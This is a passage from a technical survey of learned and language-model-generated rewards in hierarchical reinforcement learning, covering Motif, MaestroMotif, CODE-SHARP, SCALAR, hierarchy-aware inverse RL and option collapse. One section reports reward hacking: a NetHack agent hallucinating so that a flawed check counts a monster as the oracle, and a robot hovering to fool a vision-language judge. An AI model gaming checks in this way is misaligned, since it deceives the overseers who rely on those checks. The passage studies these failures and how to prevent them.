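In NetHack, the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fighting monsters and collecting items. Short messages such as "The door opens." appear on 10 to 20% of screens. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was better for the player. The model could also decline to choose. A neural network then learned a reward r that agrees with the choices, on the assumption that the model prefers situation s₁ to s₂ with probability

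P(s₁ ≻ s₂) = exp r(s₁) / (exp r(s₁) + exp r(s₂))

The training loss for each pair is

- −log P(s₁ ≻ s₂) if the model prefers s₁;
- −log P(s₂ ≻ s₁) if it prefers s₂;
- the average of these two if it has no preference.

Suppose the current rewards are 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, so that P(s₁ ≻ s₂) is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the language model preferred s₁, 1.31 if it preferred s₂ and 0.81 if it had no preference. In the no-preference case, equal rewards would lower the loss to 0.69, so training moves the two rewards closer together.

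The recordings don't need to include actions, and the players don't have to be experts, because the model judges only what happened. An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Motif learns a single reward for the whole game, but small changes to the prompt produced different behaviour. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt to prefer players who fight led to 150% more kills, and a prompt to prefer players who maximise their gold led to 106% more gold.

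### MaestroMotif: one reward for each option

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, used such changes of prompt to create a set of options. They described five of them. The Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. Training then has four steps:

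1. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 compares pairs of observations once for each option, and a separate reward is fitted to each set of answers with the loss above.
2. A larger version, with 405 billion parameters, writes code that determines where each option can start and when it stops.
3. The larger model also writes a policy over options for training, based on a description such as "alternate between the Ascender and the Descender".
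4. Reinforcement learning trains each option on its own reward while this code switches between them.

For a new task, the larger model writes a new policy over options as code, and the options stay unchanged. It tests the code in a small simulation that it also writes, and can revise the code up to three times.

Messages alone did not give the annotating model enough context for these more specific judgements. Klissarov and colleagues also gave it the player's dungeon and experience levels, along with how the player's situation had changed over the last 100 steps. A status of "hungry", for example, is an improvement for a player who was fainting but a decline for one who was full. Without the extra statistics, performance dropped to about 30% of its full level.

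The preference loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the options' rewards can have different constant offsets, as they can with AIRL. These offsets are harmless in MaestroMotif because its policy over options is a program that doesn't compare the options' learned values. The method also normalises each reward, which removes any constant offset.

Even with good reward functions, most of the options failed to increase their own rewards when each trained in separate episodes. The Merchant, for example, can learn little until the agent can reach a shop. When all five trained in the same episodes, the simpler options improved first and brought the agent to places where the others could practise.

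### New tasks without further training

The table compares MaestroMotif with a language model that chose every action, a Motif agent trained on each task, and an agent trained on the true task reward plus the game score. The figures are success rates, except in the three rows marked "number", which give averages.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Language model as player | Motif, trained on the task | Task reward and score |
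| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trade with shopkeepers (number) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Learn an item's price (number) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Learn whether items are cursed (number) | 1.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Golden Exit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
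| Level Up & Sell | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The last three tasks each combine several goals. In Golden Exit, the agent has to move between the first three levels until it has 20 gold pieces and has defeated 25 monsters, then try to quit the game. In Level Up & Sell, it has to gain experience on the first level, sell an item and survive another 300 steps. In Discovery Hunger, it has to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach the Delphi. MaestroMotif's success rates on these tasks are low, but every baseline failed completely, including those trained for several GPU-days on each task.

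These three combined tasks are also the best test of reuse, because the agent has to run its options in new orders and under new conditions. The tasks involving shops and altars are much closer to what the options learned in training. For example, the Worshipper's prompt specifies players who identify cursed items, and one of the tasks measures how many items the agent identifies in this way.

Extra information does not explain MaestroMotif's advantage. When the researchers gave the same descriptions and generated code to the language model acting as the player, its success rate in reaching the Gnomish Mines rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Motif stayed at 9% with equivalent information. However, the language-model player was a 2024 Llama model, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

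People also gave the code-writing model considerable help. For Discovery Hunger, they explained in the prompt how the two parts of the dungeon connect, pointed to existing functions for moving between them, and said that running the Discoverer in the Mines would find food. Even so, the published example of the code marks the food as eaten the second time it selects the Discoverer there, without checking. The model is later prompted to write code that reads such values from the game, so the version that ran may have been better. An error like this can make the task fail even if every option has a perfect reward.

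This experiment tested option transfer, since the agent kept its options and received a new policy over them. The learned rewards were good enough to train useful options, but nobody used them to train a new agent in a changed game. To measure what the learned rewards contribute, someone could train the same five options on simple hand-written rewards, such as 1 for reaching a lower level, and keep everything else the same. If those options performed as well, the language model's judgements would have saved work without improving performance.

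### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward function. *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write reward machines. A reward machine divides a task into stages, moves to the next stage when a certain event occurs, and can give a reward for doing so. Its current stage records progress, as HIRL's progress vector does. The language model also writes code to detect the events, and it writes an instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent's policy receives the instruction as a vector. Similar instructions have similar vectors, so what the policy learns about blue keys can help with red ones.

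An agent learning up to ten grid-world tasks at once needed both the rewards and the instructions. It learned little from the instructions alone, and it struggled with only the rewards because it did not know which sub-goal was active. In another test, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without more training, using a new reward machine made up of familiar sub-goals. The agent reused its policy, and the new machine specified which sub-goal came next. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

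*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) comes closer to reusing the sub-goal rewards themselves. Each of its reward programs checks whether the agent has achieved one goal and lists that goal's prerequisites. For a stone pickaxe, the program calls the wood-gathering program if the agent has no wood, the stone-mining program if it has no stone, and the table-building program if no table is nearby. An agent learning to make the pickaxe therefore receives the old rewards along the way and has to learn only the final step. The old rewards remain valid because the environment stays the same.

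In Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the method produced about 90 such programs. A language model then wrote code that combined the learned skills, much as in MaestroMotif, to attempt four tasks with up to 11 parts each. The agent scored 50.5 overall without further training, compared with 47.9 for an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then fine-tuned on each task, and 12.2 for agents trained only on the tasks.

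Bornemann and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained agent and every success check but replaced the linked programs with flat ones that list all the prerequisites in order. The score dropped to 14.1. Because the success rewards were the same, this large drop came from how the programs guide the agent from one sub-goal to the next. The flat programs couldn't adapt to the agent's situation at each step, and their longer lists gave the language model more chances to make mistakes.

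### When the model is wrong about the task

A language model can write a sensible reward for a sub-goal but misjudge what the agent needs before attempting it. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes options for Craftax, writes code for their rewards and lists the materials they require. Its first plan for mining a diamond called for 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. The method corrects such estimates by showing the model the first successful attempts. It shows each attempt in full because the agent may have picked up missing materials on the way.

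These corrections raised the full method's success rate at collecting a diamond from 67.3% to 88.2%, compared with 46.9% for the best baseline. Another task was to eat a plant that takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the game's manual does not mention that the agent has to keep itself alive while it waits. Removing the corrections reduced success on this task from about 91% to zero.

Zabounidis and colleagues then changed the game's recipes after training. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, success in collecting a diamond fell from 88.1% to 5.4%, about the same as for ordinary PPO. Success recovered to 86.1% after the model examined new successful attempts and corrected the requirement. The reward for making the pickaxe was presumably still right, since it depended on having a better pickaxe, but the old plan started the option with too little iron. An option's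 reward can therefore remain correct after a change that makes its initiation set wrong.

SCALAR also partly solves the two-door problem described earlier, where an option learns the best way out of a room but ignores the rest of the journey. When SCALAR trains a sequence of options, each one also receives credit for the rewards that later options collect. The option for collecting iron can therefore learn not to rush to the ore if that would leave the agent badly hurt beside an enemy. But this credit depends on which options come next, so it may need updating when a new task uses a different order.

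Training only the sub-goals that a task seems to need can leave an agent without other useful skills. SCALAR's main version entered the dungeon in 58.4% of attempts, compared with 96.5% for the best baseline. The baselines got a reward for every achievement in the game, including fights that were not strictly necessary, so they learned combat skills that helped them survive in the dungeon.

### How an agent can exploit these rewards

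Motif led the agent to exploit a task in which it had to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward added to the task's own, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts but almost never went below the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mould, kill it and eat it, which made the agent hallucinate. It then avoided fighting until another monster happened to look like the oracle, and the game's success check counted this as finding the oracle.

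The error was in the hand-written check, but an agent trained only on the task's reward did not find it. The agent trained with Motif's reward had learned to survive for thousands of steps, which made the exploit possible. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that work well separately produce the wrong behaviour together. With a slightly reworded prompt, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle. When the researchers changed the check to exclude hallucinations, Motif still did well but succeeded less often.

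MaestroMotif trains its options without any task reward, which avoids this combination. The options could still exploit their learned rewards, and some of the prompts look like attempts to prevent that. The Discoverer's prompt favours players who find gold or scrolls "but do not drop them", perhaps because an agent could otherwise keep dropping and picking up the same item. As a further safeguard, MaestroMotif divides the reward for an observation by the cube of its count over the last 20 steps, so an observation with a count of 2 earns an eighth of its usual reward.

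For robots, the judge is often a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) warns that false positives are a particular problem, because the robot learns to seek out the states that the model wrongly accepts. Suppose an option ends with a reward of 1 when the model classifies the gripper as holding a cup. Grasping the cup takes 50 steps, but the model also accepts a gripper hovering in front of it, which takes only five. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering is worth 0.95 and grasping 0.61, so the robot learns to hover. To reduce this problem, the paper uses a few demonstrations to adjust the wording of the model's prompt before training starts. Checking the judge in this way takes fewer demonstrations than learning a reward from scratch.

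Rewards for partial progress can create a different loophole. A robot rewarded whenever its progress increases could keep earning reward by repeatedly dropping an object and picking it up again. *Grana* (2026), a reward model for long robot tasks, resets progress on the current sub-task after a failure but keeps the credit for completed ones. If the robot's reward is the change in this score, dropping the object cancels the reward for picking it up, so repeating the cycle earns nothing. The same cancellation makes potential shaping safe.

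### Faster learning is not the same as reuse

Much recent work uses language models to supply rewards within a single task. In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) had a model write rewards for sub-goals such as picking up a key and opening a door. In a small grid world, an agent learned faster and more reliably with these than with a whole-task reward from the same kind of model. This comparison isolates the benefit of dividing the reward into sub-goals, which the MaestroMotif experiments don't. But the agent was trained and tested on the same task, so the result doesn't show whether the rewards would work in another task.

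Language-model agents can also train on sub-goal rewards. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, generate and validate milestones for tasks on websites, then use a learned potential to reward progress between them. *Multi²* (2026) splits the agent into a planner that chooses sub-goals and an executor that carries them out. In a simulated household, the executor gets a separate reward for its sub-goals, while the reward for the full task stays the same. Both methods address the difficulty of learning from a single reward at the end of a task. Training a new executor with the same executor reward on tasks that combine the sub-goals differently could test whether that reward is reusable.

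In robotics, *ELEVATE* (2026) provides clearer evidence that skills can be reused. A four-legged robot began a sequence of seven tasks with one controller and added three more as it failed at tasks. It then used the new controllers in later tasks, and averaged at least 98.4% success on each of five tasks that the original controller could not do. As in MaestroMotif, the robot reused skills, so its high success rates do not show whether a reward would transfer.

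### What the model needs to see and know

Most of these methods depend on observations that are easy to turn into text or code. Motif's reward is based only on the game's messages, so it cannot distinguish between two screens that have no message. SCALAR needs a symbolic description of the state, such as the number of pieces of iron the agent has. In most of its tests, CODE-SHARP gives the language model the game's source code, and there is no equivalent for a robot in a real kitchen.

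CODE-SHARP did work with less information in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulation of household rooms, where the language model received only a description of the kitchen's initial state. Across 98 kitchen tasks, the agent had a median success rate of 66.7%, compared with zero for two earlier methods. Its success rate was only 6.9% on tasks with four or more sub-tasks.

Images can replace text while the agent is acting, although training may still require more than images. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison fine-tuned an image model to recognise the current sub-goal from the screen, using labels derived from the game's internal state. In one case, after the agent had opened the door and dropped the key, the model correctly identified the next sub-goal as reaching the exit, while the labelling rule incorrectly gave it as picking up the key again.

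The method's contribution is harder to separate from the language model's prior knowledge. Players have written a great deal about NetHack, and Motif performed well even when its prompt contained no information about the game, so Llama 2 had evidently already learned what good play looks like. Bornemann and colleagues found that when their method had little information about the environment, its performance depended heavily on the language model's prior knowledge. *MimicAgent* (2026) reports that model-written rewards are often brittle, particularly for less familiar robots such as four-legged ones with wheels. It instead has the model write a reference motion for the robot to imitate, which the paper argues is easier than designing a reward.

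Motif's success rate rose with the size of the Llama 2 model that compared the messages, and MaestroMotif's performance rose with the size of the model that wrote its code. Today's models are stronger than the ones in these experiments and would probably make fewer mistakes about familiar games. They may also contain more information about those games, so higher scores on NetHack or Craftax would not show whether the rewards work in an unfamiliar domain.

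A better test would use rules that the model couldn't have learned beforehand. In one of CODE-SHARP's grid worlds, the rules for combining objects change at random in every episode. The agent got a red key in over 37% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for an earlier method that also used a language model to suggest goals. The linked programs could call different prerequisites depending on what the agent found. However, the language model had access to the source code, which specifies the possible rules. SCALAR's changed recipes are a stricter test in this respect, because the model's original requirements were wrong and it had to correct them from the agent's experience.

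## What happens when the demonstrator's own sub-goals are misread?

A method that infers a reward from demonstrations must assume how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions, which researchers call a behaviour model. Most methods assume that the demonstrator weighs each action separately and makes occasional random mistakes. People often rely on familiar routines instead, so a routine can be a sensible choice even when some of its steps look poor. A method that ignores these routines can infer a preference from what is only a habit, and the error carries over to every new task that uses the learned reward.

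### The commuter who never considers a bicycle

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a commuter who crosses a city by taxi or on foot because both have worked well before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be the fastest way, but the commuter never thinks of it. Standard IRL assumes the commuter considered the bicycle and rejected it, so it may infer that the commuter likes sitting in taxis.

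Suppose the journey's combined cost in time and money is 6 by bicycle, 8 by taxi and 12 on foot, and the commuter chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(−cost). A rival explanation is that the commuter enjoys taxis so much that a ride costs only 4. The table compares the two explanations after the commuter takes a taxi five days in a row.

| Learner's assumption | Chance of a taxi, true costs | Chance of a taxi, if the commuter enjoys them | Odds for the wrong reward after five rides |
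| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The commuter considers all three | 11.9% | 88.1% | about 22,000 to 1 |
| The commuter considers only taxi and walking | 98.2% | 99.97% | about 1.1 to 1 |

With more data, the first learner assigns a higher probability to the wrong reward. An assistant that used this reward to plan the journey would book a taxi even if a bicycle were available. The second learner still assigns nearly equal probability to the two rewards, which is reasonable because a commuter who only considers walking and taxis would take the taxi under either reward.

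Misreading sub-goals adds to the ambiguity about the reward that remains even when the behaviour model is right. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both the reward and the behaviour model from behaviour. It also cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong behaviour model almost always leads to a wrong reward. When actions are continuous, even tiny errors in the behaviour model can produce very large errors in the reward.

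There is good evidence that people plan hierarchically. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), ten people planned deliveries in a town with a bottleneck between its parts. When asked to name any one place on the shortest route, they tended to name the bottleneck. *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and Coutrot, 2025) reports that experienced drivers also plan hierarchically. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) explains such sub-goals as a way to save planning effort, and reports a large experiment in which this idea predicted which sub-goals people chose.

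Planning in pieces misleads IRL only if it produces a worse route than another that the learner assumes the person considered. People do sometimes take such routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied travel-card data from around a strike that closed part of the London Underground in February 2014. About one in 20 of the regular commuters it affected kept their new route afterwards, presumably because it was better. Habit was not the only cause, because commuters were more likely to switch in areas where the Tube map distorts distances most. Some had probably chosen their old route because of a wrong belief about distance, which a model of their habits alone would miss.

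### Adding up the possible explanations

Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical RL (BIHRL), assumes that the demonstrator chooses among options, including single actions, with probability

P(o | s) = exp(βQ(s, o)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, o′))

A higher β means that the demonstrator picks the best option more reliably. The Q values take into account that later choices will be noisy too. An option can therefore be attractive even if its route is slightly too long, because it replaces a string of error-prone decisions with one practised skill.

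The learner sees only the actions, which may fit several sequences of options. Each such sequence is called a parse. For each candidate reward, BIHRL adds up the probabilities of all the parses:

P(actions | reward) = Σ over parses [P(actions | parse) × Π P(oₖ | sₖ)]

It then multiplies the result by the reward's prior probability and divides by the total over all candidates to get the reward's posterior probability.

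Suppose a driver moves east twice and ends up at their office, which is near the destination but not on the shortest route. The driver may have chosen "east" twice or chosen the option "go to the office", which is available only from the starting cell. One candidate reward treats all roads alike, while the other makes this road pleasant to drive on. For simplicity, suppose the driver is equally likely to choose the option under both rewards.

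| | All roads alike | Pleasant road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing "go to the office" at the start | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Choosing "east" at the start | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Choosing "east" in the next cell | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| First parse: "east", then "east" | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Second parse: "go to the office" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both parses together | 0.62 | 0.70 |

If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, the probability that all roads are alike is now 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.70) = 0.47. Without the option, the chances of choosing "east" at the start rise to 0.25 and 0.5, assuming the driver's relative preferences among single moves stay the same. The totals become 0.05 and 0.25, and the probability that all roads are alike falls to 0.17. The two moves are therefore strong evidence of a pleasant road if the learner ignores the option, but weak evidence if the learner includes it.

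### The simulated taxi driver

Cundy and Filan tested BIHRL on a problem that Dietterich had used for MAXQ. A taxi driver in a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to their destination. Each move gives a reward of −1 and a successful delivery gives +20. The learner knows this, but does not know which cells, up to a maximum of five, are free to enter. (The paper counts about 6.7 million possible rewards, which appears to count each order of the same cells separately. There are 68,406 different sets of cells.)

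The simulated driver had options that led to cells near two of the landmarks, but not to the landmarks themselves. When the learner was given these options, it continued to assign high probability to the true reward as the number of observed journeys grew. Standard Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward less and less probability, as in the commuter example.

In a harder test, the learner had to infer the options as well as the reward. It considered all 697 possible sets of up to three options, where each option led to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five journeys, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while standard Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03.

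This is a large difference, but the test favoured BIHRL. The driver was simulated with the behaviour model that BIHRL assumes, its options were among those the learner considered, and the 0.55 is for a learner that used the correct β. With a human driver, all three conditions could fail.

### Wikispeedia

The second experiment used recorded human games of Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start on one Wikipedia article and try to reach another in as few clicks as possible. Cundy and Filan gave the simulated player a reward of −1 per click and +20 for reaching the target, so the learner had to infer only the target. Each option led to one of the pages that appeared most often in the training games, such as United States, Europe or Earth.

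About 150 options fitted the games best. The simulated player chose links within an option fairly reliably (β = 3) but chose between options much less reliably (β = 0.4). The researchers find this plausible because most players may be good at finding 100 to 200 familiar topics and much worse at finding the rest.

The learner saw the first few clicks of a game and had to tell the real target from a random page equally far from the player's current page, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding options raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%, which increased the margin over guessing by a third. This accuracy was similar to that of an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' text, but lower than that of one with hand-designed features.

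Part of the gain may arise because options that lead to popular pages make clicks towards those pages more likely, and players may choose them just because they have many links. A useful control would be a model without options that adds a bonus for popular pages. If it also reached 66%, the result would be little evidence that players plan in options.

### Why the method does not scale

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide a recording of n actions into consecutive pieces, because each action except the last may or may not be followed by a cut. That is 512 for ten actions and 524,288 for 20. Not every piece matches an option, but some match several. Cundy and Filan's algorithm lists every sequence of options that fits the recording. Cundy and Filan left out the few Wikispeedia games with more than 20 steps because they required too much computation. They considered dropping improbable sequences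 early, but this could discard the right one if the behaviour model is inaccurate.

In this model, the choice of the next option depends only on the current state, so the learner can keep a running total for each point in the recording instead of the full list. The work then grows with the square of the recording's length rather than exponentially. Option-GAIL uses a similar running score, but it keeps the most probable sequence, whereas BIHRL needs the sum over all sequences.

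The number of possible option sets is a more serious obstacle. In a grid with 25 cells and four moves, there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies, each of which could belong to an option, so there are 2^(4²⁵) possible sets. (The paper's formula swaps the numbers of states and actions.) Allowing only options of the form "go to this page" helps, but not enough, since there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 150 pages from 1,000. The learner must also solve the planning problem again for each set it tries, because changing the options changes the value of every choice. In Wikispeedia, the researchers avoided this search by choosing pages based on how often they appeared in the training games.

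The intention-switching method of Sheng and colleagues scales better with the length of a recording. Once its network has read the observations, the method can label each step separately, so the work grows only with the number of steps times the number of intentions. But each intention has its own reward, and there is no overall reward to explain why the demonstrator switches between them. For example, the method could separate travelling to work from travelling home without revealing whether the commuter likes taxis. It also needs a finite table of states and a known or estimated model of the dynamics.

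### Is the sub-goal part of the job?

BIHRL treats options as the demonstrator's shortcuts for reaching a goal. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) instead treats sub-goals as part of the task itself. In its warehouse task, each job has one or more lists of items, and on each trip the worker has to collect everything on one list, in order, before going to a delivery point. The model infers the number of lists and their contents using the same Chinese restaurant process as Michini's method.

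Detours are the strongest evidence. If the worker goes out of their way to pass item 5 on every trip, that item is probably on the list. The model can also learn from trips without detours. Suppose an efficient route has a one in two chance of passing an item. The chance that eight trips would all pass it by coincidence is 1 in 256, so if they all do, the worker probably meant to collect it.

Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 people eight trips for each of 22 jobs and asked them to infer the list of items each job required. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for a version that analysed each trip separately and 0.495 and 0.267 for two simpler rules. In a simulation, a helper used the model to guess which items a worker needed and fetch one of them. After observing a few trips, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the lists.

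However, the participants had learned beforehand that workers follow lists, so they did not have to decide whether a stop was necessary or just a habit. The model cannot make that distinction either. Suppose a worker always passes shelf 5 because that is the only route they know. The model would put item 5 on the list, and an agent that learned from it would still visit the shelf after a shortcut opened. BIHRL could attribute the detour to an option and let the agent take the shortcut. But if the item was on the list and the candidate rewards didn't include collecting it, the agent would leave it behind. A learner that handles both cases needs to consider required stops and habitual routes together.

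The two models also differ in how the demonstrator chooses a plan. In BIHRL, the probability that the demonstrator chooses an option depends on the option's value. In the warehouse model, workers ignore efficiency when choosing lists, which Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Learning from rankings instead

*SPLASH!* avoids part of this problem by comparing better and worse behaviour, so it needs no model of why a person chose each option. The test was a capture-the-flag game between two teams of two boats, where people chose among seven ready-made options such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat".

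The researchers first trained a policy over options to copy 50 human demonstrations. They then made it choose options at random between 50% and 100% of the time, and ranked games with less randomness above those with more. The learned reward has to give the better game a higher total, under the same kind of preference loss that Motif uses. Three further steps adapt it to long games between opponents:

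- It compares sampled states from whole games, since short clips might show different sub-tasks.
- It discards a pair if the supposedly better game had a lower score or a worse result.
- It favours rewards that end above their starting level in a win and below it in a loss.

Imitation worked much better with options. The policy that copied people's choices of option won 99 of 100 games against a standard opponent, while a policy that copied the low-level actions from the same demonstrations won two. This result comes from behavioural cloning, before the method learns any reward.

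The reward learned in *SPLASH!* followed a game's score much more closely than the reward from D-REX, an earlier method that also ranks behaviour by its randomness. Both methods used the same policy over options, so the options do not explain the difference. But *SPLASH!*, unlike D-REX, used the score to select its training pairs, which gave its reward an advantage on this measure. Removing this selection made the reward noisier.

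No agent was trained on the learned reward. In three games on the Charles River in Boston, real boats running the copied policy won one, lost one and drew one. These games tested only whether the copied policy worked outside the simulator, though the paper presents them as support for the accuracy of the reward.

We also can't learn from rankings what the demonstrator prefers about things that never happen in the recordings. Random versions of the commuter's routine would mix taxis and walking in different proportions, but none would include a bicycle, so the learned reward for cycling would depend on how the reward function happened to generalise.

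### Short foresight, scripts and questions

Limited foresight, like a limited set of options, can lead to an odd choice. A commuter who looks only a few minutes ahead might also take a taxi if fetching the bicycle takes ten minutes and saves time only later. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model limited foresight in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They train several policies on one shared reward. Each policy counts rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. A separate network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

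The method correctly predicted 64.7% of people's actions when they crossed a simulated road, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL, and 71.8% when they drove on a simulated motorway, compared with 62.9%. Yet its reward was consistent with standard AIRL's. A better model of how people plan can therefore improve predictions without noticeably changing the reward, which is another reason to be careful with the Wikispeedia result.

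Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, start with a prewritten hierarchy, in which making soup might consist of chopping an onion and then cooking. For each possible goal, they compare the best plan that fits the observed actions with the best plan overall. The closer the two are in probability, the more likely the goal. They use one representative plan instead of summing over all explanations. After seeing the first 20% of a cook's actions, their method's top guess was the right meal in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.0% for an earlier method. After 80%, the earlier method did better, at 91.5% compared with 80.3%, partly because it assumes that cooks follow optimal plans, as the simulated cooks did.

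Unnecessary actions are a particular problem for methods that must explain every observed action. When the researchers added one unnecessary "add milk" action to a recording of someone making spaghetti carbonara, the earlier method inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. The new framework can in principle treat the milk as irrelevant, but the researchers had no planning software that could do this.

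Some routines may be explainable without a goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, and Bayesian inference weights them by how well they fit. In a grid world, the method predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did, but the participants were acting out ten prepared scripts, so the test favoured a method that looks for scripts. The programs also predicted scripted agents in new grids better than the baselines did. For the commuter, such a program might be "take a taxi to work", which predicts well but doesn't show whether they would prefer a bicycle. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) also infers programs, but these describe a task's sub-goals and constraints, and the method evaluates them by whether a planner with limited abilities would have produced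 the demonstration.

If behaviour fits both a habit and a preference, the learner can ask the user which it is. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for a user's unstated sub-goals among the bottleneck states of a task. Its method tracks which ones the user has confirmed or ruled out and uses this to plan its questions. In the warehouse, one question about item 5 could settle whether the behaviour is a habit or a preference, which the eight recorded trips could not show.

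## Why do learned options fail to be reused?

Even a correctly inferred sub-goal is of little use if the agent can't learn an option that reaches it reliably and stops in the right place. Several common failures come from how options are trained and can occur with any reward. An option can shrink to a single step or run for the whole task, and even a good one can end in a state that the next option never encountered in training. When options help, much of the benefit may come from better exploration, which a simpler agent can sometimes match.

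### How options collapse

Bacon and colleagues' option-critic method compares the value Q of continuing with an option to the value V of choosing again. It raises the option's termination probability β when the advantage, Q − V, is negative and lowers β when the advantage is positive.

Suppose two options, X and Y, are worth 10 and 9 in some state, and the policy over options picks the better one 95% of the time. The state's value is then 9.95, so X has an advantage of 0.05 and Y has one of −0.95. Training makes Y stop much sooner and X run slightly longer. Y then gets little practice and falls further behind, so X may end up controlling the whole task. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, found this pattern on simulated robots, where one of option-critic's two options quickly took over. A noisy value estimate can also make the agent switch to the neglected option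 at the wrong moment, and a walking robot may then lose its balance.

Options become shorter when V is the value of the best option. The best option's advantage is then 0 and every other option's is negative, so updates can raise the termination probability β but never lower it. Suppose options X and Y are equally good, but their estimated values fluctuate. X falls slightly behind in some updates and Y in others, so both termination probabilities rise until both options stop after every step. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) found that, without a correction, the termination probability in Atari games quickly rose to 100%. The total reward doesn't counteract this, because single actions are enough to solve any MDP.

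*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that option-critic collapses into ordinary RL when its options shrink to one step or when one option runs for the whole task. Neither case leaves a separate skill to reuse, because a one-step option no longer contains one and transferring a whole-task option is the same as transferring the old policy.

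Liu and Jing (2026) proved in *When Do Options Help?* that a termination rule trained on total reward can't reliably help. If the rule and the policy over options use the same values, the running option is never worth more than the best one, so the rule always stops it. If the policy over options explores but the rule does not, the rule can block exploration by continuing with the option that currently looks better. In the four rooms, learned termination reduced the number of steps to the goal by 12–24% with two options but increased it by 11–37% with eight.

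Methods avoid this kind of collapse if they fix where each option stops, as SWIRL does with sub-goal regions and MaestroMotif does with generated code. But oIRL trains its options with PPOC, the same software that Kamat and Precup used for their option-critic baseline, so its options may collapse too. If one option controlled the agent nearly all the time, the other options' rewards would get hardly any training data, and the method would in effect learn a single reward.

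### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to charge the agent for switching. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage, so an option that is nearly the best keeps running. Harb and colleagues developed this into a deliberation cost η, which represents the effort of choosing again. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is

η(1 − γκ)

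With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.02 per step for a one-step option and about 0.002 for an option with κ = 0.9. In the maze-like game Amidar, options trained with this penalty lasted much longer and ended mostly at intersections.

The difficulty is choosing η. The table gives final scores for the version that takes the cost of future switches into account.

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
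| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

Raising the deliberation cost from 0.025 to 0.030 reduced the Asterix score by almost three-quarters. The scores have no error bars, so some of these changes may be due to chance. A simpler version, which counts only the immediate switch, improved all four scores with the deliberation cost set to 0.020. However, *The Termination Critic* found that options are highly sensitive to the deliberation cost, tending either to stop everywhere or never to stop.

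This sensitivity is a particular problem for transfer because the effect of the cost depends on the size of the rewards. If the rewards in a new task are ten times larger, the same η has about a tenth of the effect, and options that were stable in the old task may become shorter during fine-tuning.

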